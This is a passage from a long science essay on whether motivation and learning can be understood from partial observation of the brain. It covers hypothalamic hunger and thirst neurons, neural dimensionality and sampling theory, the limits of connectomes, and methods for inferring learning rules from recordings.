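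Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one earlier estimate gave it as many as 1,000 cell types. The atlases identified thousands of types across the brain, but found the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Different areas of the cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus mostly repeat the same types. Chen and Macosko describe the difference as a power law,

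number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)^k,

with k below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. To illustrate, if k were 0.1, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only 26 per cent more types. If k were 1.2, it would have about 16 times as many.

The atlases are good evidence that the genome specifies more detail in these deep regions than in the cortex, but weaker evidence that the detail is a reward function. Chen and Macosko point out that swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in a precise sequence, timed to avoid breathing in food, and that the brain has to run hundreds of such patterns. Many of the specialised cells may therefore control the body without rewarding anything. The match with Byrnes's division is also imperfect, because Chen and Macosko leave the thalamus, one of the most varied regions, out of the steering subsystem.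 The atlas data are independent support for Byrnes's theory, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not, because they credit him with inspiring the concept.

The variety of cells also makes a small region harder to study than its size suggests. Researchers can hope that what they learn from one patch of cortex will apply to others. Chen and Macosko warn that this approach may fail in the steering subsystem, where most cell types are very rare, and they call for an exhaustive study of thousands of types. If one neuron in 1,000 belongs to a particular type, a random sample of 1,000 neurons has a 37 per cent chance of missing that type. Understanding motivation from a small part of the brain might therefore require observing nearly all of that part.

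### Eight hundred hunger neurons

More direct evidence comes from switching cells on. Aponte and colleagues (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, studied neurons in the hypothalamus that produce a signalling molecule called AGRP. They altered these neurons in mice so that light would make them fire. Activating only 800 of them made the mice eat voraciously within minutes, without training. The mice ate more when the researchers activated more neurons, or stimulated them faster or for longer. The stimulation made the mice eat rather than drink.

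The team changed what a mouse was trying to do by controlling about one in 90,000 of the roughly 70 million neurons in its brain. This is among the most encouraging results for anyone who hopes to understand motivation from a small region.

Someone who recorded the same neurons only during meals could easily conclude that they had nothing to do with eating. The neurons become more active as an animal goes without food, but they fall quiet within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite, and they stay quiet throughout the meal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, a later study of these cells, attributes the continued eating to a long-lasting chemical signal that the neurons release beforehand. To explain the eating, an observer would need to know about that signal as well as the neurons' firing.

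Destroying the neurons gives mixed results too. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, a review, reports that adult mice starve to death if the neurons are destroyed, but that destroying them in newborn mice has little effect on feeding. The 800 neurons are enough to start a meal in an ordinary adult, but a mouse that loses them as a newborn evidently develops another source of motivation to eat.

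### A lever that predicted salt

A few cells, such as hunger neurons, can change an animal's current state. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) shows experimentally how that state can combine with what the animal has learned.

Robinson and Berridge repeatedly showed rats a metal lever just before giving them a solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. They then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium, a condition the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although intense salt had always tasted unpleasant to them.

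The simple learning rule cannot explain this. If the lever's value had reached −0.875, it would have stayed there until the rat tasted the salt again and found it good. The result makes sense if the rat had learned to predict the taste itself, and its brain worked out how good that taste would be from its present need for sodium:

value = p × w(state),

where p is the learned prediction of a salty taste, and w is −1 normally and +1 when sodium is low. With p = 0.875, the lever's value changes from −0.875 to +0.875 as soon as the state changes, without any new learning.

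This fits Byrnes's theory well. "Am I about to taste salt?" is one of the predictions Marblestone mentioned to Patel, and the steering subsystem could supply w. But we can't tell from the behaviour where the brain does the multiplication. Robinson and Berridge found signs of raised activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes would count as learning regions, as well as in the midbrain and ventral pallidum.

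Other experiments complicate the result. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food do not always press less when full, or more when hungry, until they have eaten that food in the new state. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Byrnes discusses the apparent contradiction with the salt experiment in *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. One difference is that the salt-deprived rats were drawn to an object that signalled salt, whereas the lever-pressing rats had to choose an action for its result. An innate rule may change the appeal of a signal at once, while the value of a plan depends more on experience.

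### Thirst across the whole brain

The main evidence against looking only in a small region comes from recordings throughout the brain. In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019) recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice that had been kept short of water. Licking a spout gave the mice a drink after one odour but nothing after another. The mice worked for a few hundred trials until they had drunk enough, and the researchers kept recording while the mice then ignored the odours.

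In thirsty mice, the odour that signalled water triggered activity in every recorded region within about 300 milliseconds, before the first lick at about 860 milliseconds. In sated mice, the same odour produced only a brief response. Between trials, when there was no odour, the background firing of 35 per cent of the neurons also changed as the mice became sated. These neurons made up a large fraction of every region.

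Thirst might be understood without observing most of the brain, because activity that reflects a state may have no part in causing it. Some of the microprocessor's transistors, for example, followed the picture's brightness without directly setting it. Thirst could change how alert a mouse is or how much it moves, and either could change firing almost anywhere in its brain. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues found in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* that a mouse's spontaneous movements affect activity throughout its brain.

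To test the direction of causation, Allen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons near the hypothalamus in seven mice that had already drunk enough. The mice started working for water again, and stopped when the stimulation ended. Of the neurons whose background firing had fallen as the mice became sated, 67 per cent fired more during stimulation, and of those whose firing had risen, 71 per cent fired less. Stimulating a small group of cells had returned much of the brain towards its thirsty state, which the passage of time alone would not explain.

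The widespread activity might still be necessary for thirst to have any effect. Stimulating the thirst neurons shows that they can start the process, but other regions have to recognise the odour and move the tongue. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* reports that the thirst signal leaves its source along at least three parallel pathways, and that its effects on drinking can be separated from its effects on the heart and blood vessels. To find out which other regions are necessary, researchers would have to block them, one at a time or in groups, while stimulating the thirst neurons.

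Allen and colleagues trained a program to distinguish thirsty from sated mice by their brain activity. During stimulation, the program classified activity in several regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex, as thirsty. It still classified activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex as sated, perhaps because activity there reflected how much the mouse had recently drunk. The mice worked for water anyway, so thirsty behaviour does not require a thirsty pattern in every region, although it may require one in some.

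Widespread activity can make partial observation easier. A single pattern across the recorded neurons distinguished thirsty from sated mice throughout each trial, and the researchers obtained nearly the same pattern over time using only 20 neurons per region. In regions throughout the brain, they could tell whether a mouse was thirsty much better than by guessing, using 20 neurons from a single recording. An observer can therefore detect thirst from almost any region, but has to record from the regions that produce it to learn what makes the mouse thirsty.

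### Objections to the division

The most basic objection is to the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind has many innate specialised modules, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. Others compare evolution to pretraining, which would mean a newborn's cortex already contains useful parameters. If any of these critics are right, some innate motives could depend on structure in the cortex, and even a perfect account of the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave them out.

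The division also resembles the "triune brain", Paul MacLean's discredited theory that evolution added an emotional brain and then a rational one on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that MacLean was wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. He divides the brain by what its parts do rather than how old they are, and he thinks both subsystems are ancient. This answers the objection about evolution but does not establish that the boundary is in the right place.

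The steering subsystem is also not completely fixed. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the relative strength of innate drives. They compare this to updating a variable in a program rather than training a network, and Byrnes makes the same distinction. If the distinction holds, the rules could still be innate, but an observer would also need to know their current settings, because two people with the same rules could differ in how strongly each rule operates.

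Byrnes gives several arguments for tracing even motives such as friendship and justice to the steering subsystem. One is that a reinforcement-learning program whose reward is always zero never develops any aims. This shows that such a system needs a source of reward, but not that the hypothalamus and brainstem are the only source in people. Another argument uses the philosopher David Hume's principle that statements about what is can't establish what ought to be. Byrnes argues that a cortex that only predicted its sensory inputs would learn facts without preferring any outcome. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's principle.

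More direct evidence comes from rodents, in which researchers have found groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting, social contact and aggression. Marblestone's essay cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory that identified circuits there for the unpleasant effects of isolation, which make a mouse seek company. The evidence in people is mostly case studies of patients. Chen and Macosko cite reports that stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These reports show that stimulating a small area can trigger a complex emotion, but not that the area contains everything the emotion depends on.

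Marblestone is enthusiastic about the theory but describes it in Asterisk as "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing the proposed predictors without a better map of the brain would be a somewhat unguided search.

### What a small region could explain

Innate drives are the part of motivation most likely to be explained by a small region of the brain. If Byrnes's division of the brain is roughly right, a full account of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show what an animal finds good or bad before it has learned anything. The evidence is strongest for bodily needs, since researchers can make a mouse eat or drink by stimulating a few cells. The evidence is much weaker for human curiosity or a sense of justice.

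Observers could also learn a good deal about the present motivational state from a small region, at least for hunger and thirst, if they follow it over time and not only during a meal.

Reward signals are harder to understand from a small part of the brain, because the brain can compute them from learned information. In an example from Marblestone's essay, young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Some of their dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. An observer could record this signal without knowing why one note scored better than another. The instruction to copy a tutor may be innate, but the tutor's song is stored in the bird's memory and differs from one bird to the next. In the spider example, the steering subsystem also reacts to a prediction that depends on a learned concept.

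Learned value lies mostly outside the small region. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which he thinks arise from both drives and learned knowledge. Identical twins start life with nearly the same genes, and so presumably with very similar innate rules, but one may want to be a surgeon and the other a farmer. Both may be seeking the respect of people they admire, a drive that would help explain why each has an ambition but not why the ambitions differ.

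Byrnes's theory suggests where to look for part of the answer. If a few thousand predictors carry information from the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem, an observer could record them while the first twin thinks about the future. The recording might show that she found a thought attractive and that it triggered the reactions that go with being admired. To learn that the thought was about surgery, the observer would have to ask her, infer it from her behavior, or read it from her cortex.

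## How many neurons must be recorded, and what a wiring diagram leaves out

Reading a thought about surgery from someone's cortex would require recording from a region with billions of neurons, and no method can record more than a small fraction of them. Whether a fraction is enough depends partly on how independently the neurons' activity varies. If it mostly rises and falls together in a few patterns, a modest sample of neurons might capture those patterns.

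### Counting dimensions

Suppose an experimenter records M neurons. Their firing rates at any moment are the coordinates of a point in a space with M axes, and the point moves as the rates change. If there are only two neurons and they always fire at the same rate, the point stays on a diagonal line, and one number describes both rates.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the point varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Call the variances along these directions μ₁, μ₂, … , μ_M. A common measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio,

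D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_M)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_M²).

D ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to M, when it is spread evenly over all M directions. Three neurons with variances of 4, 1 and 1 give D = 36/18 = 2.

Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, compared 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects. In each, a few dimensions captured much of the variation in the activity of a far larger number of neurons. This could mean that brain activity is simple, or that the experimenters gave the animals simple tasks.

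### How a task limits dimensionality

If an experimenter shows an animal eight pictures many times and averages the responses to each, the result is eight points. These points span at most eight dimensions, whether the experimenter records 100 neurons or 100 million.

Gao and colleagues extended this reasoning to continuous movements. A monkey's reach lasts a time T, about 600 milliseconds, and the pattern of activity takes a time τ to change appreciably. The activity can therefore turn in a new direction only about T/τ times, and the exact limit on D is √(2/π)·T/τ. If the monkey reaches in every direction around a circle, the angle supplies a second limit of the same form. The angles span 2π radians, and the activity changes appreciably only when the angle changes by some amount Δ. Multiplying the two limits gives what Gao and colleagues call the neural task complexity:

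NTC = (2/π) · (T/τ) · (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ).

They proved that D can't exceed either this number or the number of neurons recorded. They then calculated it for two monkeys that had reached towards eight targets while electrodes recorded from their motor and premotor cortex.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| τ (milliseconds) | 126 | 146 |
| Δ (radians) | 1.82 | 1.91 |
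| Task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

By this reasoning, recording all the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above 10.5 or 8.6, as long as the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones. Discarding some of the recorded neurons should also make little difference. When Gao and colleagues discarded up to two-thirds of monkey H's neurons and half of monkey G's, the dimensionality of short stretches of the data hardly changed.

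They conclude that activity in the motor cortex is about as varied as the task and the smoothness of the activity allow. This is slightly overstated, since monkey G's activity reached only about half the limit. But the low dimensionality clearly isn't good evidence that the motor cortex is simple, because a simple task would have produced it anyway.

### Why a few hundred neurons might do

The number of dimensions is easier to get right than the shape of the activity. Knowing the shape requires knowing the distances between activity patterns, such as those for a leftward and a rightward reach. The squared distance between two patterns is the sum, over all N neurons in the region, of the squared difference in each neuron's firing rate between the two patterns. An experimenter who records a random sample of M neurons can estimate this sum by adding up the M recorded terms and multiplying by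 N/M.

If the differences between two patterns of activity follow a bell curve across the population, a random sample of 200 neurons typically gives the distance between the patterns to within about 5 per cent, and it hardly matters whether the region has a million neurons or a billion. But if the patterns differ in only 100 neurons out of a million, a random 200 will miss all of them 98 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore works when the activity that matters is spread across many neurons.

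To preserve the whole shape, the sample has to get every distance roughly right at once. The chance of a serious error in any one distance falls exponentially as the sample grows, so protecting a million distances takes only about twice as many neurons as protecting a thousand. This is the idea behind random projection, a mathematical technique for squeezing data into fewer dimensions while keeping distances nearly intact. Gao and colleagues used it to estimate how many neurons are sufficient:

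M = (K/ε²) · (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃),

where K is the number of task parameters (such as time and angle), ε is the largest acceptable fractional error in any distance, and the c's are constants. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons. The total number of neurons in the region appears only inside a logarithm, so going from a million to a billion increases that term by just half. (An earlier version of the formula, in Gao and Ganguli's review, left out N and divided by ε instead of ε², which made the requirement look lighter.)

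For a monkey reaching to points all over a sphere, they estimated that the task complexity is about 25 and that at least 300 neurons must be recorded for an error of 20 per cent.

Gao and colleagues could not compare a sample with the whole motor cortex, so they treated their recorded sets of 109 and 42 neurons as entire populations and drew smaller samples from them. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the movement's length, as the theory predicts. Random neurons also did about as well as random mixtures of all the neurons, which are what the mathematics covers. These results are good evidence that 40 neurons can represent 109, but much weaker evidence that 109 can represent 500 million, because the test included only recorded neurons.

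A neuron in the cortex may receive signals from around 10,000 others and must use them to respond to the state of a much larger circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured widely shared patterns of activity because they make this possible, and that neuroscientists, who also observe only some of a circuit's neurons, benefit by accident.

### Where sampling is least safe

The theory assumes that activity changes smoothly as the task changes and that the recorded neurons are a fair sample of the rest. If electrodes pick up large or very active cells more often, the sample isn't fair. Gao and colleagues add that the second assumption can also fail when neurons in different places do different jobs, or when a region contains several types of cell. The theory suits well-mixed regions, and they name the prefrontal, parietal and motor cortex and the hippocampus as likely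 examples. The hypothalamus and brainstem look like much worse candidates because of the many rare cell types that Chen and Macosko describe there.

Even a perfect reconstruction of the shape would provide only limited understanding. It could show how the population's activity unfolds during a reach without showing which neurons cause which changes. Gao and colleagues think the mixing that makes sampling work also makes it doubtful whether anyone should try to say what each neuron does.

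### From hundreds of neurons to a million

In 2017, Gao and colleagues noted that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, researchers would need another 100 to 200 years before they could record the timing of every spike from all the neurons behind a complex behaviour in a mammal. Electrodes have improved since. A probe described in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* has 4,416 recording sites along a 45-millimetre shank, though it uses only 384 at a time, and several probes together can record thousands of neurons in a macaque.

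Microscopes can record many more neurons, but more slowly. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* puts the limit of light beads microscopy at about a million neurons measured twice a second. That would give one or two measurements during a 600-millisecond reach.

Recordings of more neurons have yielded higher estimates of dimensionality. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues reported recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 2,800 natural images. The variance along the nth principal component fell roughly as 1/n, so there was no point at which the remaining components became negligible.

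If the variance of the nth component falls as 1/n, the number of dimensions in a recording depends heavily on the measure used. For 1,000 components, the participation ratio is about 34, but capturing 80 per cent of the variance takes about 220 components. For 10,000 components, the two figures are about 58 and 1,400.

None of this exceeds Gao and colleagues' limit, because 2,800 images allow up to 2,800 dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalyzed the mouse data with a measure that allows for curved shapes and found a dimensionality of about 150 for the full set of images, but only about 15 for a random 32 of them. It therefore treats the complexity of the stimuli as a main cause of the measured dimensionality.

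The 1/n rule is now in dispute. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) used new statistical tools to separate signal from noise and found that the later components in mouse visual cortex shrink faster than 1/n, which makes the response substantially lower-dimensional than people had thought. But *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that a single power law holds in people across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and argues that methods that keep only the largest components miss most of the information about what a person is seeing.

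Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) posed the biggest challenge to small samples in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*. They imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that the dimensionality of neural activity kept growing with the number of neurons recorded. Half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions, which were related to the animals' behaviour. The researchers attribute the growth beyond these to an increasing number of internal variables with no immediate link to behaviour. The activity patterns in the additional dimensions were fine-grained and stretched across the cortex, so recording more densely in one small area would not replace recording widely.

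A mouse has a finite number of neurons, so "unbounded" has to mean that the growth did not stop within the range Manley and colleagues measured. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* derives a limit on dimensionality from a different model, and its discussion attributes the contrast with their result to differences in method. Other laboratories may be able to check, because Alipasha Vaziri, the corresponding author of the million-neuron study, and his team are helping researchers at Stanford and University College London build the same kind of microscope (Medical Xpress, 2024).

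### Richer behaviour and the extra dimensions

Manley and colleagues' result and the limit from task complexity can both be right, because the limit applies to activity averaged over many repetitions of a task. If a mouse is more alert on some trials than on others, or is thinking about something else, averaging removes most of the difference, so it would hide the kind of internal variables that Manley and colleagues describe.

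The limit also rises quickly as behaviour gets richer, because each new parameter multiplies it. With the values for reaching, each extra angle multiplies the task complexity by about 2.7. A task with ten such angles would have a limit of about 70,000, which is too high to be useful for a recording of a few hundred neurons. Longer behaviour raises the limit too. If activity changes appreciably every 136 milliseconds, an hour of behaviour that never repeats allows about 21,000 dimensions.

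The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the limit, since it depends on the logarithm of the task complexity. In the formula above, it rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters once there are many of them. But rich behaviour rarely repeats exactly, so experimenters lose the averaging that the formula relies on. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli studied a simpler case in which noisy responses to P stimuli lie near a space of K dimensions. They found that recovering the responses requires M and P both to exceed K and, roughly,

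SNR · √(MP) > K,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of a neuron. With K = 20 and an SNR of 0.1, 200 neurons and 200 stimuli would be on the borderline, and so would 400 neurons and 100 stimuli. The size of the whole circuit does not appear in this rough condition, but K does, and K is what richer behaviour increases.

Whether the extra dimensions matter depends on what the observer wants to know. Predicting how a mouse is moving may require little beyond the sixteen behavioural dimensions. But the mouse's memory of where it last found water might account for a tiny part of its cortical activity and have no visible effect until it is next thirsty. Small variance is poor evidence that a dimension is unimportant, as the super weights in language models showed.

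It's also possible that many of the extra dimensions do little. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* analysed spontaneous activity in the visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. The number of shared dimensions rose as the analysis included more neurons, but the percentage of variance that the neurons shared stayed about the same. The additional dimensions described finer patterns in the shared activity. Recordings alone can't show whether these finer patterns affect an animal's later behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to disturb them while leaving the large patterns alone.

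### What a connectome does not contain

A connectome can include every neuron in a brain, but it records none of their activity. It is closer to a list of which weights exist in an artificial network than to the values of those weights. In the network that adds modulo 23, every hidden neuron connects to all 23 inputs and all 23 answers, so a map of its connections would look the same before and after training. A brain's connectome is more informative because most pairs of neurons have no direct connection, and the map can include the number of synapses between connected neurons.

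Two neurons are enough to show what is missing. Suppose neuron A receives an outside input of 1, A has ten synapses onto B, and B has ten back onto A. If w is the strength of A's effect on B, v is the strength of B's effect on A, and both neurons simply add up their inputs, their steady activities are

a = 1 + v·b and b = w·a, so a = 1/(1 − wv).

Circuits with the same wiring diagram can have different values of a. If each synapse has a strength of 0.05, then w = v = 0.5 and a is about 1.33. If each has a strength of 0.09, a is about 5.3. If B inhibits A instead of exciting it, with a strength of 0.05 per synapse, a is 0.8.

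Recording the activity of both neurons resolves the uncertainty here, because w = b/a and v = (a − 1)/b. In a larger brain, a connectome could reduce the amount of recording needed. If each neuron's output synapses all had the same strength and sign, researchers would have to work out 166,700 strengths for the male fly's connectome, one per neuron, instead of more than 300 million. They would still have to find out how each neuron responds to its total input. The assumption is also strong, since animals learn at least partly by changing the strengths of individual synapses.

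The standard method of mapping also misses most of the chemistry. Marblestone told Patel that electron microscopes show cell membranes clearly but reveal few details of the molecules at each synapse. E11 Bio, which is trying to make brain mapping cheaper, uses light microscopes instead. Light does not damage the tissue, so researchers can wash the tissue and examine it repeatedly for different molecules. This would produce a map labelled with cell types and the molecules at each synapse. Marblestone acknowledged that even with such a map, researchers would not necessarily know the synaptic strengths or be able to simulate the neurons. He suggested also recording activity in some brains and training a model to predict that activity from the brains' structure.

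Some influences on neurons do not pass through synapses. Neurons release signalling molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with, and non-neuronal cells called glia also affect activity. A neuron's behaviour can also depend on which of its genes are active. The hunger neurons described earlier keep a mouse eating through a chemical signal that outlasts their firing. A wiring diagram would not show this signal or whether the mouse was hungry when it died.

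### Different settings, same behaviour

Measuring all the missing values might be unnecessary if many combinations of them give the same result. In the two-neuron circuit, A's activity depends only on the product wv, so it is 1.33 whether w and v are both 0.5 or one is 0.25 and the other is 1. These combinations lie on a curve, which is analogous to the sloppy directions in a trained network's weights.

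Living circuits appear to have this kind of freedom. Gao and Ganguli mention models of central pattern generators, the circuits that produce rhythmic movements such as walking and chewing. In these models, widely different conductances (how easily ions pass through a cell's channels) can produce similar behaviour. Researchers have also observed that conductances vary together across animals, and Gao and Ganguli suggest that cells may be adjusting one conductance to compensate for another.

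An observer may therefore be able to explain the rhythm without knowing the exact value of each conductance. But measurements from different animals can't safely be combined. Averaging the circuits with strengths (0.25, 1) and (1, 0.25) gives a circuit with both strengths equal to 0.625. A's activity is 1.64 in this averaged circuit, but 1.33 in both real ones. The two real circuits also react differently to damage. If a drug reduced w by 0.2, A's activity would fall to 1.05 in the first and 1.25 in the second.

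Gao and Ganguli recommend studying all the models that fit the data, not just one. They describe work on the network of genes that controls cell division in yeast. A huge number of networks could produce the same cycle, and only 3 per cent of them were more robust than the real one. For neural circuits, they suggest finding the properties shared by every network that can do a task and measuring those in real brains. Properties that vary among these networks may just be accidents of how each one learned.

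### Mapping a mouse and part of a person

Most of these omissions don't undermine Marblestone's case for connectomes, because he wants a map to rule out theories of how the brain learns, not to predict activity by itself. If researchers had a million candidate theories, 20 independent yes-or-no facts that each eliminated half of the remaining theories would leave about one. He argues that neuroscientists now establish such facts extremely slowly, through separate, specially designed experiments, whereas a connectome would supply many at once. It could not, however, distinguish between theories that predict the same wiring.

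The connectomes completed in June and September 2026 were both of flies, and a mouse's brain has about 420 times as many neurons as the male fly's map. Marblestone cited a Wellcome Trust report that put the cost of a first mouse connectome at several billion dollars. He said E11 Bio and others were trying to reduce this to the low tens of millions. The lower figure is a target for technology still in development, and Marblestone has a stake in it because he runs the organisation behind E11 Bio.

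Marblestone takes a human brain to be about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's. If mapping a mouse brain cost $10 million to $30 million and the cost rose in proportion to size, mapping a whole human brain would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. The hypothalamus, at 0.3 per cent of the brain, would cost $30 million to $90 million. The entire steering subsystem is less than a tenth of the brain, so it would cost at most $1 billion to $3 billion. This helps explain why he proposes mapping all of a mouse's brain but only the steering subsystem of a person's. He thinks focused work costing between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars could make real progress, and that doing it within ten years would take a very big push.

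A map of the human steering subsystem alone would show fibres arriving from the cortex and amygdala but not the circuits they came from, and those circuits contain much of what a person has learned to want. The mouse map could help to identify where the fibres start, as long as the two species are wired alike. It would help least with any social drives that mice do not have.

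## Testing partial observation where the answer is known

A neuroscientist who records a sample of neurons can't check the sample against the rest of the brain, or look up which learning rule the brain uses. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes that until very recently, researchers couldn't track a circuit's many synaptic weights in a behaving animal together with the neurons that drive their changes.

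Artificial networks avoid these problems. A researcher can train a network with a known rule, or plant a known behavior in it, and then hide most of the network from an investigator. If the investigator still gets the right answer, the visible part was enough to answer that question.

### Identifying a learning rule from summary statistics

Nayebi and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, ran this test on 1,056 simulated networks. They used four learning rules:

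- Gradient descent with momentum follows a running average of recent gradients.
- Adam also adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight.
- Feedback alignment sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights. Exact gradient descent would need copies of the network's forward weights, which a real neuron probably has no way to obtain.
- Information alignment also has separate backward weights, but adjusts them during training so that they come to resemble the forward ones.

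For each layer, the researchers recorded aggregate statistics, such as medians and overall sizes, of the weights, the activations and the step-to-step changes in the layer's activity. A referee calculated in the paper's published reviews that there were 26 statistics at 21 moments in training, or 546 numbers. The researchers then trained a linear classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a small neural network to identify the rule from these numbers. The classifiers did not receive the architecture or the loss function.

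The classifiers identified which of four learning rules had trained a network more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, using statistics of weights, activations or activity changes alone. They also worked on architectures and training tasks they had not been trained on, and when they received only part of the training history. Feedback alignment was the easiest rule to recognise. The rules that trained networks best were harder to tell apart. A linear classifier could separate them using weights or activity changes, but not always using activations.

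A simple case shows how a few averages could reveal the rule. Suppose one weight has a constant gradient of 1 and another has a constant gradient of 0.001. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first weight by 1 and the second by 0.001. Adam moves both by about 1, because it divides each step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. With many such weights, an observer could tell which rule was used from the average and median movement alone.

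Nayebi and colleagues next sampled fewer units and added noise to the measurements, using two of the rules and one architecture, the image classifier ResNet-18. Statistics of the weights had been among the most informative when the researchers could measure everything exactly, but statistics of the activations were more robust to these changes. The researchers suggest that recordings from several hundred neurons, repeated at intervals throughout learning, may be a good basis for identifying a rule.

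This is encouraging for neuroscientists, who can record activity far more easily than synaptic strengths. Sampling neurons also greatly reduces the number of weights that can be measured, since an observer sees a connection only if the sample includes the neurons at both ends. A random tenth of the neurons in two layers exposes only a hundredth of the weights between them. But the test with few units covered only two rules, so a guess would have been right half the time. It does not show that several hundred neurons could distinguish dozens of rules.

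### When the true rule is not on the list

A classifier trained on four rules always picks one of the four, even if the network it is classifying learned by a fifth. Its confidence is little help in detecting this error. Suppose the four rules assign a set of recordings probabilities of 10⁻²⁰, 10⁻²³, 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻²⁵. If the four are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, and to be the only possibilities, the first rule's probability given the recordings is 99.9 per cent. Yet a rule that nobody included might have assigned the same recordings a probability of 10⁻⁵.

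The learning rule a brain uses is quite likely not among the four candidates. The referees doubted that these candidates, all variants of learning from an error signal, were representative of brains. One wanted to see Hebbian rules, under which a synapse changes according to the joint activity of the neurons it connects. Another suspected that the classifiers might partly be detecting how well each network performed, and asked for a comparison of networks with exactly the same accuracy. The same referee pointed out that the simulated networks started from random weights, whereas an animal starts with whatever it inherited.

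Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) raise a related difficulty in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*. The classifiers were trained on networks with known learning rules, and nobody has a collection of brains whose learning rules are known. Portes, Schmid and Murray propose predicting how each type of rule would change neural activity and checking which prediction holds.

Their method uses a brain-machine interface, in which a decoder like those for the motor cortex moves a cursor. The experimenter chooses the mapping from neurons to cursor and can change it suddenly. Suppose there are two neurons and only the first now moves the cursor, so the true mapping is (1, 0). An animal that learns by trial and error will, on average, change its activity in that direction. An animal that corrects its errors directly needs an internal estimate of the mapping. If that estimate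 is (0.8, 0.6), its activity will change in the direction of the estimate instead. In simulated networks, Portes and colleagues could use activity to distinguish the two types of learning without access to the weights. The test requires the animal's estimate to be wrong, which is a reasonable assumption just after the experimenter has changed the mapping.

*Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* separates trial-to-trial changes in the choices of rats and mice into learning and noise, and compares how well candidate rules explain the learning. Some rules explained it far better than others. The method also shows what the candidates fail to capture, which gives some protection if the true rule is not among them.

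A longer list helps too. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, replaced the list with a formula. If x is the activity of the neuron sending a signal, y the activity of the neuron receiving it and w the strength of the synapse, the change in strength is

Δw = the sum of θ·x^α·y^β·w^γ, with each exponent equal to 0, 1 or 2.

This gives 27 adjustable coefficients θ, and many familiar rules are special cases. For example, Oja's rule, Δw = xy − y²w, has two nonzero coefficients. Mehta and colleagues simulated a network that learned by Oja's rule and recovered the rule from its activity. The fit remained accurate when they recorded only half of the output neurons, but it was less accurate when recordings were both sparse and noisy. They also gave their model the same architecture as the simulated network, an advantage that neuroscientists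 may not have.

They then applied a similar method to 18 fruit flies choosing between two odours for a reward. The best fit included a term that weakened synapses in proportion to their strength, which suggests the flies were actively forgetting. A version in which learning depended on the difference between actual and expected reward seemed to fit most flies better, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.067).

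Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, allowed the learning rule to take almost any form. They used two numbers, sensitivity to the stimulus and bias to one side, to describe a mouse's tendency to choose left or right, and trained a neural network to predict how these numbers change after each trial. The network predicted the choices of mice not used in training better than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning rule. A version that could also use earlier trials predicted them better still, and indicated that mice learned more from a trial that followed a run of rewards.

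Even this flexible method can exclude the true rule. When Liu and colleagues simulated a learner whose updates depended on past trials, the version of the method without memory missed that dependence entirely. They also warn that several rules can fit binary choices about equally well, so the choices don't determine a unique rule. A rule for sensitivity and bias also doesn't identify which synapses changed.

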